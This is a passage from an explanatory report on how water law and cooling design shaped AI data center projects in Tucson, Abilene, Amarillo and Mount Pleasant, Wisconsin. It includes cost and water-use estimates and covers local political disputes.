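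The Arizona Department of Real Estate's *Subdivided Land Definitions* defines subdivided land as land split into six or more lots, parcels or shares for sale or lease, so a company that builds a campus for itself on one parcel is not subdividing land. The statute also exempts land sold for a development that has an industrial use permit. The permit has its own supply test, but it only requires the groundwater to last for the term of the permit, which is at most 50 years. The state can waive that test if local geology makes the supply too hard to determine.

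The 100-year rule can still affect a data center that buys city water. To keep its state approval, a city must have enough water for all its customers, so its council may have to choose between supplying a large industrial customer and supplying future houses. The council doesn't face that choice when a data center has its own groundwater right.

Arizona lawmakers responded to the Phoenix halt with *Senate Bill 1611* (2025), which lets farmers in the Phoenix and Pinal management areas permanently give up irrigation rights in return for credits that support new subdivisions. An acre near Phoenix earns up to 150 acre-feet of credits, or 1.5 acre-feet a year for 100 years. Data center developers do not need these credits, though they may compete with home builders for the same farms.

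### Tucson's offer and the council's refusal

In June 2025, Pima County's supervisors voted 3–2 to sell the Project Blue site to a company working with the developer, Beale Infrastructure. The sale depended on Tucson annexing the land, which would have let the city supply water to the site.

Under the plan described on the City of Tucson's *Project Blue* page, the first phase would use drinking water for cooling for less than two years, and the campus would then switch to reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater for uses other than drinking. Tucson's reclaimed system also carries cleaned-up groundwater from a contaminated site near the airport. Beale would pay more than $100 million for the infrastructure, including an 18-mile pipeline large enough to serve other users.

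At full size, this campus and a second one inside the city would have used about 1,910 acre-feet a year, or 6 percent of Tucson's reclaimed supply. The city was using only about 40 percent of that supply. Some of the rest refilled the aquifer or supported habitat along the Santa Cruz River, and some flowed out of the region.

The draft agreement capped each site's water use and required Beale to replace every gallon. Beale could fund its own conservation projects or pay an offset charge of about $750 per acre-foot, or $1.4 million a year at full size. The city could shut off the water if Beale did not comply. Critics doubted that Tucson could enforce these terms.

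The council voted unanimously on August 6 to end negotiations and abandon the annexation. Water was only one reason. The Arizona Daily Star reported that Paul Cunningham was most worried that residents would pay for new power supplies. Lane Santa Cruz objected to the secrecy around the project and to building a huge data center in a desert. Nikki Lee said her constituents did not want it and should not carry the burden of "the AI race." Tim Thomure, the city manager and a former head of Tucson Water, said the utility could have served the campus, but that the decision was up to the mayor and council alone.

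Later that month, the council adopted an ordinance that makes large water users apply for service and show how they will conserve water. Until then, a company with the right zoning could get almost unlimited city water, according to AZ Luminaria. The ordinance lets Tucson review future data centers that would use city water, but it does not cover a campus that is outside the city and has its own wells.

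### Air cooling on the same land

Two days after the vote, Beale Infrastructure said low-water cooling was viable in the region, but it had not prioritized this because the city wanted the reclaimed-water system expanded. In September, Beale told the county it would build on the same land with a closed loop and air cooling, which would "consume no water, potable or otherwise, for industrial cooling." The annexation condition did not stop the sale, because Beale said it alone had the right to waive the condition.

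Cunningham took the switch as a sign that the city had been right to refuse. He told KGUN 9, a Tucson television station, that Beale had come up with air cooling "all of a sudden" once the city refused to supply water.

In December 2025, Beale made an agreement with the county to use the new closed-loop air-cooling design and to secure its water rights through the state, the Arizona Daily Star reported. The county had no water to offer, but it could still negotiate how the developer would use the site.

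### What air cooling costs

Beale also said the new design would not increase the power it requested from Tucson Electric Power for either the first phase or the full campus. Instead, "less energy is made available for computing," it wrote in the letter, which the Arizona Daily Star published in part. This is plausible because, if the grid connection is fixed, using more power for cooling leaves less for chips.

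The size of the loss depends on which of Han and colleagues' figures is closer to Tucson: the annual gap of 6.4 to 10.2 percent between two Nevada sites, or the 25 to 35 percent saving from water cooling in company disclosures. Suppose a campus has a 300-megawatt connection and would use 1.2 times its computing load with evaporative cooling:

| Cooling and basis of estimate | Total electricity per unit of computing | Power left for computing |
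|---|---|---|
| Evaporative, assumed starting point | 1.20 | 250 MW |
| Dry, from the Nevada annual figures | 1.28 to 1.32 | 227 to 235 MW |
| Air-cooled, from the company disclosures | 1.60 to 1.85 | 163 to 188 MW |

The campus would lose 6 to 9 percent of its computing based on the Nevada figures, and 25 to 35 percent based on the disclosures. The Nevada range is a better estimate of the loss over a full year, although Tucson is hotter than much of Nevada. The higher range may be closer to the loss on the worst summer afternoons. An operator could install only as many servers as the campus can run in that heat, or install more and slow some of them down when it gets too hot.

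Watershed Management Group warned in *Protect Our Water Future, What You Can Do About Project Blue* (2025) that air cooling would need much more power. That is true for a given amount of computing, but Beale's power request limits the campus's total power, so air cooling would leave less of it for computing. With the same total as the original design, the campus should cause no more evaporation at power plants. Some of the lost computing may move to another data center, where it would use electricity and perhaps water.

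Cooling needs also depend on the type of server. On many summer afternoons, Tucson is too hot for dry coolers alone, even for chips that accept warm coolant. Servers that need colder air or liquid would require refrigeration for much more of the year, so new AI hardware might lose less computing capacity at this site than ordinary cloud servers would.

In the 300-megawatt example, the Nevada figures imply that dry cooling takes 15 to 23 megawatts away from computing. At an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $9 million to $14 million a year, so a $100 million pipeline would cost the same as 7 to 11 years of that electricity. But the lost computing is probably worth far more than the electricity to the company running the servers, so a developer that accepted dry cooling could still lose that company as a tenant.

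### Amazon's departure

Three unnamed sources told the Arizona Daily Star late in 2025 that Amazon had left because of the new cooling plan. One of them said, "Amazon is out because they can't live with air cooling." The sources also said that Beale was negotiating with Meta.

Matt Heinz, a county supervisor who supported the project, confirmed that Amazon would not be the operator, according to KGUN 9's *Amazon Web Services no longer attached to Project Blue*. He said the cooling plan changed because Tucson refused to supply reclaimed water. Beale would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon had left.

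The evidence that Amazon left is therefore stronger than the evidence for why it left. In August 2025, before Beale announced air cooling, Amazon had said that it had no commitments or agreements to develop the project. It may have had other doubts, since the project had met fierce local opposition and the county was still pressing Beale for binding promises on renewable energy and water.

Amazon uses evaporative cooling in other dry places. Amazon Web Services' *Water Stewardship in California* (2026) reports that the company's Northern California data centers cut their water use by 85 percent when they switched from their previous system to direct evaporative cooling, which evaporates water into the air that cools the servers. A company that has designed its buildings around this method might well reject a site without cooling water. This makes the sources' account more plausible, but Amazon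 has not confirmed it. If the sources are right, Tucson's refusal led the expected operator to withdraw but did not change the campus's location.

### Wells and construction water

The campus still needed water for kitchens, bathrooms, fire protection and filling the cooling loop. In January 2026, the Arizona Department of Water Resources approved two wells for Bobcat Tucson Water, a company linked to Beale. The wells rely on three grandfathered rights that together allow 96.5 acre-feet a year, according to the law firm Gammage & Burnham. These are probably type 2 rights, because the firm describes them as separable from the land.

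The department checked only that the rights were valid and that the wells met its rules, including the limits on harm to nearby wells. It did not consider whether a data center was a good use of the water. In New Mexico, opponents of Project Jupiter could argue at a hearing that a change would harm the public welfare, but Gammage & Burnham describe no comparable test for Project Blue's wells.

Beale expects to use 15,000 to 20,000 gallons a day, or 17 to 22 acre-feet a year. Filling the loop would take another 1 to 3 million gallons, and manufacturers recommend replacing that water every five to ten years. According to permit documents in KGUN 9's *Well permits disclose how Project Blue will get its water*, each well's pump can deliver 600 gallons a minute. Running all year, the two pumps could produce about 1,940 acre-feet, slightly more than the two campuses would have taken from Tucson.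 The pumps are sized for fire protection, so keeping withdrawals within the annual limit depends on metering and enforcement.

On April 24, Tucson Water revoked a portable meter after discovering that Beale's contractor had taken about 2 acre-feet of drinking water outside the city's service area to control construction dust, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Tucson pulls water access from Project Blue data center*. Beale said the contractor had followed the normal procedure, but a city spokesman told the Arizona Daily Star that the application had not made clear where the water would go. Thomure demanded that Beale replace the water.

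In May, the county cited the contractor for dust violations and threatened fines of up to $10,000 a day. The contractor blamed the loss of the meter, and Beale paused work while it looked for another supply. Cree (2026) reported in *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor* that a recycling business stopped supplying water after a public backlash. The amounts of water were small, but each interruption gave opponents some influence over a project that the city had already refused.

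Construction has continued. Kunichoff (2026) reported in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* on December 4 that crews had drilled the wells and that Beale could finish the first phase by the end of 2028. The city's page had given 2027 as the earliest year the project could start operating.

### Whether the refusal worked

If the council wanted to keep the campus out of the area, it failed, because Beale is building on the same land with the same electric utility. The county now has more say over the project than the city does. Gammage & Burnham treat the case as a warning that a city can't block a project by withholding annexation and city water when the developer can get county approval and buy groundwater rights.

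The refusal was much more effective at saving water. The original plan would have used 1,910 acre-feet a year at two sites, and the wells at this site can legally supply no more than 96.5. Even if this site accounted for only half of the original demand, the legal maximum is about 90 percent lower, and Beale expects to use far less than that. Google also changed the cooling for a planned data center in Santiago, Chile, after a dispute over water.

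The saving is less valuable than it appears from these figures because most of the water would have been reclaimed wastewater, which Tucson had plenty of to spare. The campus will draw a small amount of groundwater instead. That may still be a good exchange, since the city could use the reclaimed water elsewhere or return it to the aquifer. But the saving does little to ease Arizona's larger shortage, and researchers interviewed for Tucson Weekly's *'No Extra Water'* (2026) said data centers had not caused the state's Colorado River cuts.

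By refusing Project Blue, Tucson also gave up the pipeline, an estimated $97 million in tax revenue over ten years, and the power to meter the campus and shut off its water. Sharon Megdal, a water researcher at the University of Arizona, told KGUN 9 that a large water system would have been a better source than separate wells because a utility can plan for the whole region.

The council might have kept some of that control by offering to annex the site only if Beale used air cooling. Beale's statement two days after the vote suggests that such a deal was technically possible. Amazon might have left anyway, and air cooling would not have addressed Cunningham's concern about electricity costs or Santa Cruz's objections to the whole project.

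A March 2023 county document obtained by AZ Luminaria lists three other possible sites near Tucson, two of them at least partly within the service areas of other water providers. The neighboring town of Marana requires data centers to find their own water, but its mayor suggested that Project Blue could buy it from farms. If the refusal had forced Beale off the site, the campus might have moved only a few miles and remained under the same state groundwater law.

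## Texas: private groundwater and the Abilene campus

Texas landowners own the water beneath their land. In Arizona, by contrast, a company linked to Beale Infrastructure needed groundwater rights that the state recognized before it could drill wells for Project Blue. Texas has two very large AI projects: a 1.2-gigawatt campus at Abilene, which OpenAI and Oracle will use, and an 11-gigawatt campus that Fermi America plans near Amarillo. The Abilene campus filled its cooling loops with city water, and Fermi has contracted to buy groundwater from the city of Amarillo, so Texas's lenient groundwater law may not explain why either project is there.

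### Two kinds of water

The water in Texas rivers belongs to the state. An industrial user needs a right from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to use it, and each right has a priority date, as in most of the West.

The rule of capture governs groundwater in Texas, but roughly a hundred local groundwater conservation districts modify it. Some parts of the state have no district. Under chapter 36 of the Texas Water Code, a district can require a permit for a large well, set a minimum distance between wells and cap how much each owner pumps. It can refuse a permit if the pumping would unreasonably affect existing water supplies or other permit holders, or would conflict with the district's management plan.

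A district cannot refuse a well just because its board dislikes data centers, since the code counts industrial use as beneficial. It also cannot refuse one just because the owner plans to pipe the water elsewhere, although it can charge an export fee. In *Edwards Aquifer Authority v. Day* (2012), the Texas Supreme Court held that landowners own the groundwater under their land even before they pump it. A district that restricts pumping too severely may therefore have to compensate them, so a small district has good reason to be cautious.

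A groundwater district's strongest tool is probably a pumping cap that applies to every landowner. If the cap were 1 acre-foot a year per acre of land, a 1-gigawatt cluster that evaporated 12,800 acre-feet a year would need the groundwater under 20 square miles, while a campus with dry cooling could need only the groundwater under a few acres.

Local governments often have little say over the buildings themselves. *The 8 data centers that could transform one Texas county* (Martinez, Tauber and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 248 planned data centers in the state. Nearly half would be in unincorporated areas, where county officials have limited power to regulate development.

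Texas officials also do not know exactly how much water data centers use, according to *Data centers use lots of water and power* (Hunt and McAfee, 2026). A critic quoted in The Austin Chronicle said that planners were leaving data centers out of the demand projections for the 2027 state water plan, so towns that supply them might use up water meant for future residents. This concern is serious where a data center evaporates water, but much less so at Abilene.

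### The campus at Abilene

Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency mining company, is building the Abilene campus as part of Stargate, a program by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build 10 gigawatts of computing capacity. Work started in June 2024, and the first 200-megawatt phase had power by September 2025, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. Converge Digest puts the whole campus at 1.2 gigawatts.

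Crusoe, the campus's developer, describes the cooling system in *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025). Liquid circulates in a closed loop, and outdoor air-cooled chillers release the heat without evaporating water. Filling the system in each of the eight buildings takes 1 million gallons of city water. After that, Crusoe expects to replace about 12,625 gallons per building each year during maintenance and water testing.

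The whole campus would therefore need about 25 acre-feet of water once, plus 0.3 acre-feet a year. If its 1.2 gigawatts includes power for cooling, it would evaporate about 12,800 acre-feet a year with cooling towers, as in the earlier 1-gigawatt example.

Crusoe's yearly water figure covers only the cooling system and excludes restrooms, construction and the gas plant on the site. Permit documents that Cleanview reviewed show 360 megawatts of gas turbines. Crusoe says the campus draws mainly on the Texas grid and the turbines will "ultimately" serve as backup. Crusoe gives no figure for the turbines' water use.

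These turbines make no steam, so they need no water to condense it, but some turbines use water to control emissions or cool the incoming air. If Abilene's plant used as much water per gigawatt as New Mexico officials expected Project Jupiter to need with gas turbines, it would use about 160 acre-feet a year if it ran constantly, or 8 if it ran 5 percent of the time. Its equipment may need far less than Project Jupiter's would have, but even 8 acre-feet is about 25 times what Crusoe expects the cooling system to use.

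Crusoe says it accepted higher lifecycle and maintenance costs to save water. If the annual gap in power use between Han and colleagues' two Nevada sites held at Abilene, dry cooling would also divert 60 to 90 megawatts from each gigawatt available for computing. Crusoe points out that local wind farms often produce more than the grid can use, and this cheap surplus lowers the cost of the extra power. But the chillers use the most power on summer afternoons, when West Texas wind is often weak.

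### The Brazos River call

The city of Abilene depends mainly on reservoirs, several of them on tributaries of the Brazos River. Urban Renewal Atlas, an unsigned website, put the regional water district's reservoirs at 51.8 percent of capacity in early 2026. Texas also tested on the Brazos whether it could protect cities from users with senior water rights in a drought.

Dow Chemical runs a plant at Freeport, where the Brazos River reaches the Gulf of Mexico. On November 14, 2012, Dow told the state that it was at risk of not getting its full water supply. *Order suspending water rights on the Brazos River* (2012), from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), lists four rights that Dow held. The largest allowed 150,000 acre-feet a year for industrial and municipal use, with a priority date of February 14, 1942.

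The commission suspended rights newer than Dow's but exempted cities and power plants, citing public health, safety and welfare. Of the 845 rights it suspended, 716 were for irrigation, according to AgriLife, Texas A&M University's agricultural extension service. The National Agricultural Law Center notes that some of the exempt cities and power plants had newer rights than farmers who lost their water.

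The Texas Farm Bureau and a group of farmers sued that December, arguing that lawmakers had never authorized the commission to depart from the order of priority. The state's concern was reasonable, because a city without water cannot fight fires or run a hospital. But its policy put the whole burden of protecting cities on farmers, without paying them. It would probably also have protected water that a city sold to factories or a data center.

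A trial court ruled for the Farm Bureau, and the commission appealed and lost in 2015 (opinion by Justice Perkes). According to the commission's own summary, in a TCEQ presentation, the appeals court held that the rules exceeded its authority because they exempted preferred uses from suspension orders regardless of seniority. The Texas Supreme Court declined to review the case in February 2016. The Texas Tribune (2016) reported that cities and power generators with junior rights would have to "pay up or go thirsty" in a severe drought.

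Under the ruling, the commission can't exempt a city's junior right from the cut, but the city can lease or buy water from a senior user. In an emergency, Texas law also lets the commission transfer water to a city temporarily if the city compensates the owner.

### A data center that depends on a junior city

A call normally stops a city with junior rights from capturing new river water but does not take the water it has already stored. The city can therefore keep supplying its customers until its reservoir runs low. How long that takes depends partly on how much water it has promised to industry.

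Suppose a city uses 2,000 acre-feet a month and has 12,000 in storage when a call begins. Ignoring evaporation, it has six months of water. A 1-gigawatt cluster with cooling towers would add an average of about 1,070 acre-feet a month to that use, leaving the city with less than four months of water. The council would have to restrict the cluster, restrict everyone or find a senior user willing to sell. A campus that needed 0.3 acre-feet a year would make no noticeable difference, and the operator could probably postpone even that use.

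It is unclear whether Dow's call would affect Abilene. One of Abilene's sources, Hubbard Creek Reservoir, dates from the early 1960s, so the right to fill it is probably junior to Dow's 1942 right. But the reservoir is hundreds of miles upstream of Freeport, and officials might decide that water released there would not reach Dow in useful amounts. In that case, the call would not apply to Abilene.

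The ruling affects a dry-cooled campus mainly through its electricity supply. Many gas, coal and nuclear plants on the Texas grid use river or reservoir water to condense steam, and the commission can no longer exempt their junior rights from cuts when a senior rights holder calls for water. If several plants had to reduce output during a hot drought, a data center could run short of power even with its cooling loops full. Abilene has some protection because wind farms need almost no water and the campus has its own turbines.

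### Fermi America and the Ogallala aquifer

Rick Perry, the former Texas governor and US energy secretary, co-founded Fermi America. The company plans to build 18 million square feet of data centers on a 5,800-acre campus in Carson County called Project Matador, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). For decades, farmers in this region have pumped the huge Ogallala aquifer beneath the site faster than rain refills it.

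Under the City of Amarillo's *Water Supply Agreement* (2025), Fermi may take up to 2.5 million gallons a day (2,800 acre-feet a year) from the city's wells in Carson County. The agreement lasts 20 years, and the two sides can agree to two 10-year renewals. Fermi pays twice the rate of a similar customer inside the city. It must build two new wells, the piping to connect them and a backup generator, and give them to the city. If it has not finished by January 2027, the city has no duty to supply the water.

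The contract requires Fermi to apply equal restrictions if Amarillo rations water, and it excuses the city if drought or a supply failure prevents delivery. Fermi may not resell the water outside the project site. The contract does not require efficient cooling, even though the water price and the right to refuse service were the city's main leverage. The site is outside the city limits, so Amarillo has no authority over the development itself, according to the city's page about the project.

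The council voted 4 to 1 on October 28, 2025, to approve the contract, according to Citizen Portal's *Amarillo council approves sale of city water to Fermi America*, an automated summary of the meeting. The city says it has enough water to supply Fermi without affecting residents. That is plausible for the near term, but the contract could run for 40 years, and supply over that period depends on how much water the aquifer can still provide. Unlike on the Brazos, no senior user can make a call on this groundwater, but everyone's wells may yield less as the water level falls.

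Lubbock Lights, a regional news site, quoted a comparison that equated 2.5 million gallons a day with the water used by five to ten circles of irrigated corn. That estimate may be somewhat low. If corn needs 1.5 acre-feet per acre and a circle covers 125 acres, the same water would irrigate about 15 circles. That amount is still a small share of the Panhandle's irrigation, but Fermi has discussed buying much more. The City of Amarillo's *Non Binding MOU with Fermi America* (2025) describes purchases of up to 10 million gallons a day in three phases.

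The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Fermi America Secondary Water Main Project* also suggests larger plans. It grants an easement for a 36-inch pipe across land belonging to Pantex, the neighboring nuclear weapons plant. At a typical flow speed of 5 feet per second, the pipe would carry about 23 million gallons a day, nine times the contract's limit. Engineers often size pipes to allow for growth and firefighting, so the pipe's size does not prove that Fermi will use that much.

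Fermi's power plants could need far more water than its computers. The company plans 6 gigawatts of gas generation that uses steam, and four nuclear reactors of about 1.1 gigawatts each. Nuclear plants with cooling towers typically consume about 2.5 liters per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the four reactors would evaporate about 78,000 acre-feet a year if they ran constantly.

| Use | Gallons | Acre-feet |
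|---|---|---|
| Abilene, filling the cooling loops | 8 million, once | 25, once |
| Abilene, maintaining the cooling system | 101,000 a year | 0.3 a year |
| Abilene, if it used cooling towers at 1.8 liters per kWh | 11 million a day | 12,800 a year |
| Fermi, limit in the Amarillo contract | 2.5 million a day | 2,800 a year |
| Fermi, top figure in the non-binding plan | 10 million a day | 11,200 a year |
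| Fermi's four reactors, if they used ordinary cooling towers | 70 million a day | 78,000 a year |

Fermi therefore needs either another large source of water or a different way to cool the plants. insideHPC's *Fermi America and MVM EGI Announce Cooling Agreement for 11GW Energy Grid* (2025) describes a non-binding agreement to study hybrid towers, which combine dry and evaporative cooling, for both the gas and nuclear units. If the campus generated 11 gigawatts all year on the Amarillo contract alone, it could use only about 0.04 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. That would require almost entirely dry cooling, which is difficult to design for reactors in a place with hot summers.

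The project has moved closer to a federal license while its leadership has been in turmoil. In October 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission preliminarily recommended licensing the reactors, subject to a safety review, in *Project Matador Nuclear Units 1-4; Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2026). Later that month, Perry lost his seat on the company's board after a battle with his co-founder, Toby Neugebauer, according to *Rick Perry booted from board of Fermi data center he created* (Goldenstein, 2026). In November, *Texas Tech chair pushed Fermi data center for lucrative deals* (Goldenstein, 2026) reported that the board chair of the Texas Tech University System, which leases Fermi its land, had pressed Fermi's former chief executive for a controlling role and a contract for the chair's own oil and gas company. The deadline for the wells is weeks away, and neither the water contract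 nor the federal notice names an AI company that will use the campus.

### What drew the developers to Texas

Crusoe calls its approach at Abilene "energy-first." It cites the grid connection and some of the state's strongest wind, and presents water as a constraint to design around. The first phase had power only about 15 months after construction began. Texas probably also helped attract the campus by exempting large data centers that qualify from state sales tax on their equipment. Crusoe says the finished campus could pay property tax equal to up to 32 percent of the property tax revenue in the city of Abilene's 2025 budget, which gave local officials a strong reason to welcome it.

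Developers' explanations are weak evidence, since a company is unlikely to advertise that it came for loose water rules. The amount of water needed is stronger evidence. A campus that needs 25 acre-feet once and very little afterward could get it under almost any legal system, so the rule of capture would have given Crusoe little advantage. The cooling design does not seem to be a response to Texas law either, since Oracle (2026) calls closed-loop cooling the right choice for all its large AI campuses, including the one in New Mexico, where groundwater law is much stricter.

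Scarcity may still have influenced the design, because a landowner's right to pump is of little use if the wells can't produce enough, or if a city's reservoirs are half empty. The water researcher Robert Mace told Texas Public Radio (2025) that many data centers would struggle to get water, which would probably force them toward closed-loop cooling. Crusoe also says it considered the region's water supply.

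Groundwater law is more likely to have helped Fermi. Amarillo already held groundwater in Carson County, and its council could vote to sell it to a new industrial customer outside the city. The city did not need a state engineer's approval to change the water's use, as a seller in New Mexico or Utah would. The new wells are in the Panhandle Groundwater Conservation District and probably need its permit, but the district could not refuse one merely because the water would go to a data center.

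Even so, Fermi gave other reasons for choosing the site. In passages of its reactor application published by Lubbock Lights, Fermi emphasized that the site was next to Pantex, on land that had already been through environmental review, which would shorten permitting. The order of events fits that explanation. Fermi submitted the first part of its application on June 17, 2025, and the City of Amarillo's *Letter of Intent* (2025), which confirmed that the city could deliver 2.5 million gallons of water a day, is dated June 27. Fermi and the city may have discussed water earlier, but the company had committed to the site in writing before it had the city's written assurance, and four months before it had a contract.

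## Wisconsin: the Great Lakes Compact and Microsoft's Fairwater campus

Wisconsin has far more water than West Texas, but the Great Lakes Compact, an agreement among eight states, restricts where people may use it. Microsoft's Fairwater campus is in Mount Pleasant, a village on the edge of Lake Michigan's basin. Ninety-two percent of the village drains toward the lake and the rest toward the Mississippi River. A utility needs special approval to pipe lake water to the part that drains toward the Mississippi.

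Fairwater is one of the largest AI clusters in operation. Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin* says hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips there will train frontier AI models. Microsoft (2026) announced in June that the first building was fully operational and that it would finish a second in 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers, estimates that the computing equipment draws 369 megawatts now and will eventually draw 2,263.

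### The ban on sending water out of the basin

The *Great Lakes—St. Lawrence River Basin Water Resources Compact* (2005), usually called the Great Lakes Compact, binds Illinois, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. It generally bans diversions, including transfers of water out of the basin by pipeline, canal, tanker truck or any other means. The eight governors form the Compact's council, and the premiers of Ontario and Quebec join them for regional reviews.

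The Compact makes exceptions for places near the basin's edge. A straddling community, such as Mount Pleasant, lies partly inside the basin. Its outer part can receive lake water if a public utility supplies it and returns whatever the customers do not consume. The community's own state decides, and the other states do not have to approve, according to Great Lakes Now's *Is Wisconsin moving too fast to tap the Great Lakes?*

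A community outside the basin can also qualify if its county is partly inside, but it needs the council's approval. The city of Waukesha, Wisconsin, filed a revised application on this basis in 2013. The council approved it in 2016 but reduced the volume to 8.2 million gallons a day and limited the water to the area the city's utility already served, according to the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources (DNR). The state gave its own approval in 2021. Mount Pleasant's diversion needed only the state's approval, which took three months.

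Evaporating water inside the basin is not a diversion, and each state manages such uses itself. If a project would consume 5 million gallons a day over any 90-day period, the state must notify the other states and the two provinces, which can then hold a nonbinding review, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft Doesn’t Fear Review of Its Data Centers by Great Lakes Compact* (2026). A cluster whose cooling towers consume 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour would reach that threshold at about 440 megawatts of computing. In Wisconsin's cooler climate, a cluster could probably be larger before reaching it.

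### The water approved for Foxconn

In 2018, the Taiwanese electronics company Foxconn was planning an LCD screen factory in the part of Mount Pleasant outside the basin. The village has no water utility, so the neighboring city of Racine, which supplies its water, applied for the diversion.

Wisconsin DNR's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law and Diversion Approval* allowed Racine to send an average of 7 million gallons a day, or about 7,800 acre-feet a year, across the Great Lakes basin boundary. The agency expected customers to consume up to 2.7 million gallons a day and the rest to return to Lake Michigan through Racine's wastewater plant. The expected consumption was below the 5 million gallons a day that would have required a regional review.

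Racine did not need a larger withdrawal permit either. It already had permission to take 60 million gallons a day from the lake and was using about 17 million, partly because its water sales to industry had halved since 1995. State law also exempted the project from matching an approved water supply plan because the site was in a special zone for electronics manufacturing.

Several groups, including Milwaukee Riverkeeper and the League of Women Voters of Wisconsin, challenged the approval. They argued that the diversion did not meet the requirement that a straddling community use diverted water "solely for public water supply purposes." The Wisconsin Division of Hearings and Appeals' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law and Order* confirms that Racine's application listed no homes in the area that would receive the water. The application projected 5.8 million gallons a day for Foxconn and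 1.2 million for other businesses.

The groups had a reasonable point about the purpose of the diversion, since one company accounted for 83 percent of the expected demand. But the Compact defines public water supply by the system that delivers the water, which must serve "a group of largely residential customers" and may also serve industry. About 89 percent of Racine's customer accounts were residential. An administrative law judge upheld the approval in June 2019, according to Wisconsin DNR's *City of Racine Diversion*.

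The ruling fits the Compact's wording, but it lets a utility with enough households inside the basin send all its diverted water to factories or data centers outside. New York, Michigan and Pennsylvania had sent written comments on Racine's application. The Wisconsin DNR answered other governments' concerns in a May 2018 letter but did not need their consent.

Foxconn never came close to the 13,000 jobs it had promised and now employs about 1,100 people in the village. Microsoft has bought about 1,900 acres there, much of it originally intended for Foxconn, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft Data Centers Could Use 8.4 Million Gallons of Water Per Year* (2025).

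### What Microsoft uses of it

The utility's *2025 Report on Water Diversion* (Islam, Hartzog and colleagues, 2026) places Microsoft's first phase outside the diversion area. That phase's water stays in the basin, so Microsoft could have opened the building without the 2018 approval. Wisconsin Public Radio compared Microsoft's expected water use with the limit on the diversion, which wrongly suggests that the whole campus depends on the diversion. Microsoft also owns land in the diversion area for later phases, but the utility does not expect those buildings to operate for several years.

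Foxconn was still the only permanent customer in the diversion area in 2025. Racine sent 25.6 million gallons there that year, about 1 percent of the limit. Roughly 64 percent of that water did not return, compared with the 40 percent the state had expected in 2018. Islam and colleagues attribute much of the loss to landscaping, since water sprayed on lawns does not reach the sewer. The return figure is imprecise because the sewer meters are designed for much larger flows, according to Wisconsin DNR's *2026 Documentation of Reporting Requirements for the City of Racine Diversion* (2026).

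The utility's projections for Microsoft are small by comparison with these limits:

| Quantity | Gallons a day |
|---|---|
| Racine's permitted withdrawal from Lake Michigan | 60 million |
| Racine's average pumping in 2025 | 15.6 million |
| Limit on water sent out of the basin, as a yearly average | 7 million |
| Water sent out of the basin in 2025, average | 70,000 |
| Fairwater's first phase, average | 7,700 |
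| Fairwater's first phase, peak day | 234,000 |
| Fairwater with later phases, average | 23,000 |
| Fairwater with later phases, peak day | 702,000 |

The averages come from projected yearly use of 2.8 million gallons for the first phase and 8.4 million (26 acre-feet) with the later phases included. More than 90 percent of the facility has closed-loop cooling, and outside air cools the remaining servers. The peak is about thirty times the average because Microsoft evaporates water to cool that air only when it is hotter than 85°F, which the company expects for less than 5 percent of the year (Microsoft, 2025).

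This water passes through the equipment two to five times, and whatever hasn't evaporated then goes to the sewer. According to The Daily Reporter (2026), Microsoft expects to return about 6 million of the 8.44 million gallons a year and to replace the water in the closed loop about every six years. Fairwater would therefore consume less than a third of the water it withdraws, while a typical large data center consumes about three-quarters.

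Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the current computing power, the first phase would withdraw about 0.003 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, less than the 0.01 liters used earlier to illustrate a nearly dry site.

Microsoft told the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* that the 8.44 million gallons cover the data center "once it is fully built out," as The Daily Reporter put it. But the figure is almost exactly three times the first phase's, while Epoch AI expects computing power to grow about sixfold. Gigafact's *Is a claim that a massive data center will use only 4* (2026) also reports plans for a 15-center expansion. The projection may leave out some of what Microsoft intends to build. If water use also grew sixfold, the campus would need about 17 million gallons a year and 1.4 million on the peak day. Racine could probably still supply that easily.

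The Compact would have constrained a campus with cooling towers much more. The 2.7 million gallons a day that the state expected customers outside the basin to consume would support only about 240 megawatts of computing at 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour. At the modeled American average of 0.36 liters, they would support about 1,200 megawatts, roughly half of what Epoch AI projects for the whole campus. Microsoft would have had to keep much of the campus inside the basin or ask Racine to seek permission for greater consumption.

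Microsoft says that water did not attract it to the region. Jonathan Noble, who handles government affairs for its infrastructure, cited customer demand, access to power and industrial sites that were ready to build on. Foxconn's failed project had left such a site in Mount Pleasant.

The power plants that supply Fairwater will probably consume far more water than the campus does. At 1.41 liters per kilowatt-hour, the benchmark used earlier for a relatively low-water grid, generating electricity for the first phase would consume about 1.4 billion gallons a year, or about 500 times what Microsoft expects to withdraw on site. At half that rate, it would still be about 250 times as much. Adam Freihoefer, who manages the state's water use section, told Wisconsin Public Radio that his agency was starting to see proposals for gas plants to meet the demand for electricity.

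### How the projections became public

Milwaukee Riverkeeper asked Racine for the water projections in February 2025. The group said the utility's director called the figures confidential and told it to ask Microsoft. On September 15, 210 days after its request, the group sued the city for the records (Midwest Environmental Advocates, *Environmental Groups Sue City of Racine for Public Records on Water Use*, 2025).

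Racine released the figures two days later. City of Racine (2025) blamed the delay on a review with Microsoft to make sure the release would not violate any contracts. A city spokesperson said Racine had no nondisclosure agreement with the company, but that Microsoft had asked the city to treat certain documents as trade secrets and later waived the request.

Microsoft planned to use very little water, so keeping the figures secret probably hurt the company more than releasing them could have. Residents had no way to know how little it would use, and another company could hide a much larger demand in the same way. Wisconsin has no legal process for telling the public that a utility will supply a very large new user, according to The Daily Reporter. Microsoft announced in March 2026 that it would stop using nondisclosure agreements with local governments for data centers, but no law requires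 it or its competitors to do so.

### A new industry without a new application

Racine can supply Microsoft's later buildings under the approval it obtained with Foxconn in mind. The conditions limit the volume, area and purpose of the diversion, and require new customers to connect to the sewer when they connect to the water supply. They do not name Foxconn or restrict the water to manufacturing. Racine would need further approval to exceed the volume or serve land outside the approved area, but not to supply a data center instead of an LCD factory.

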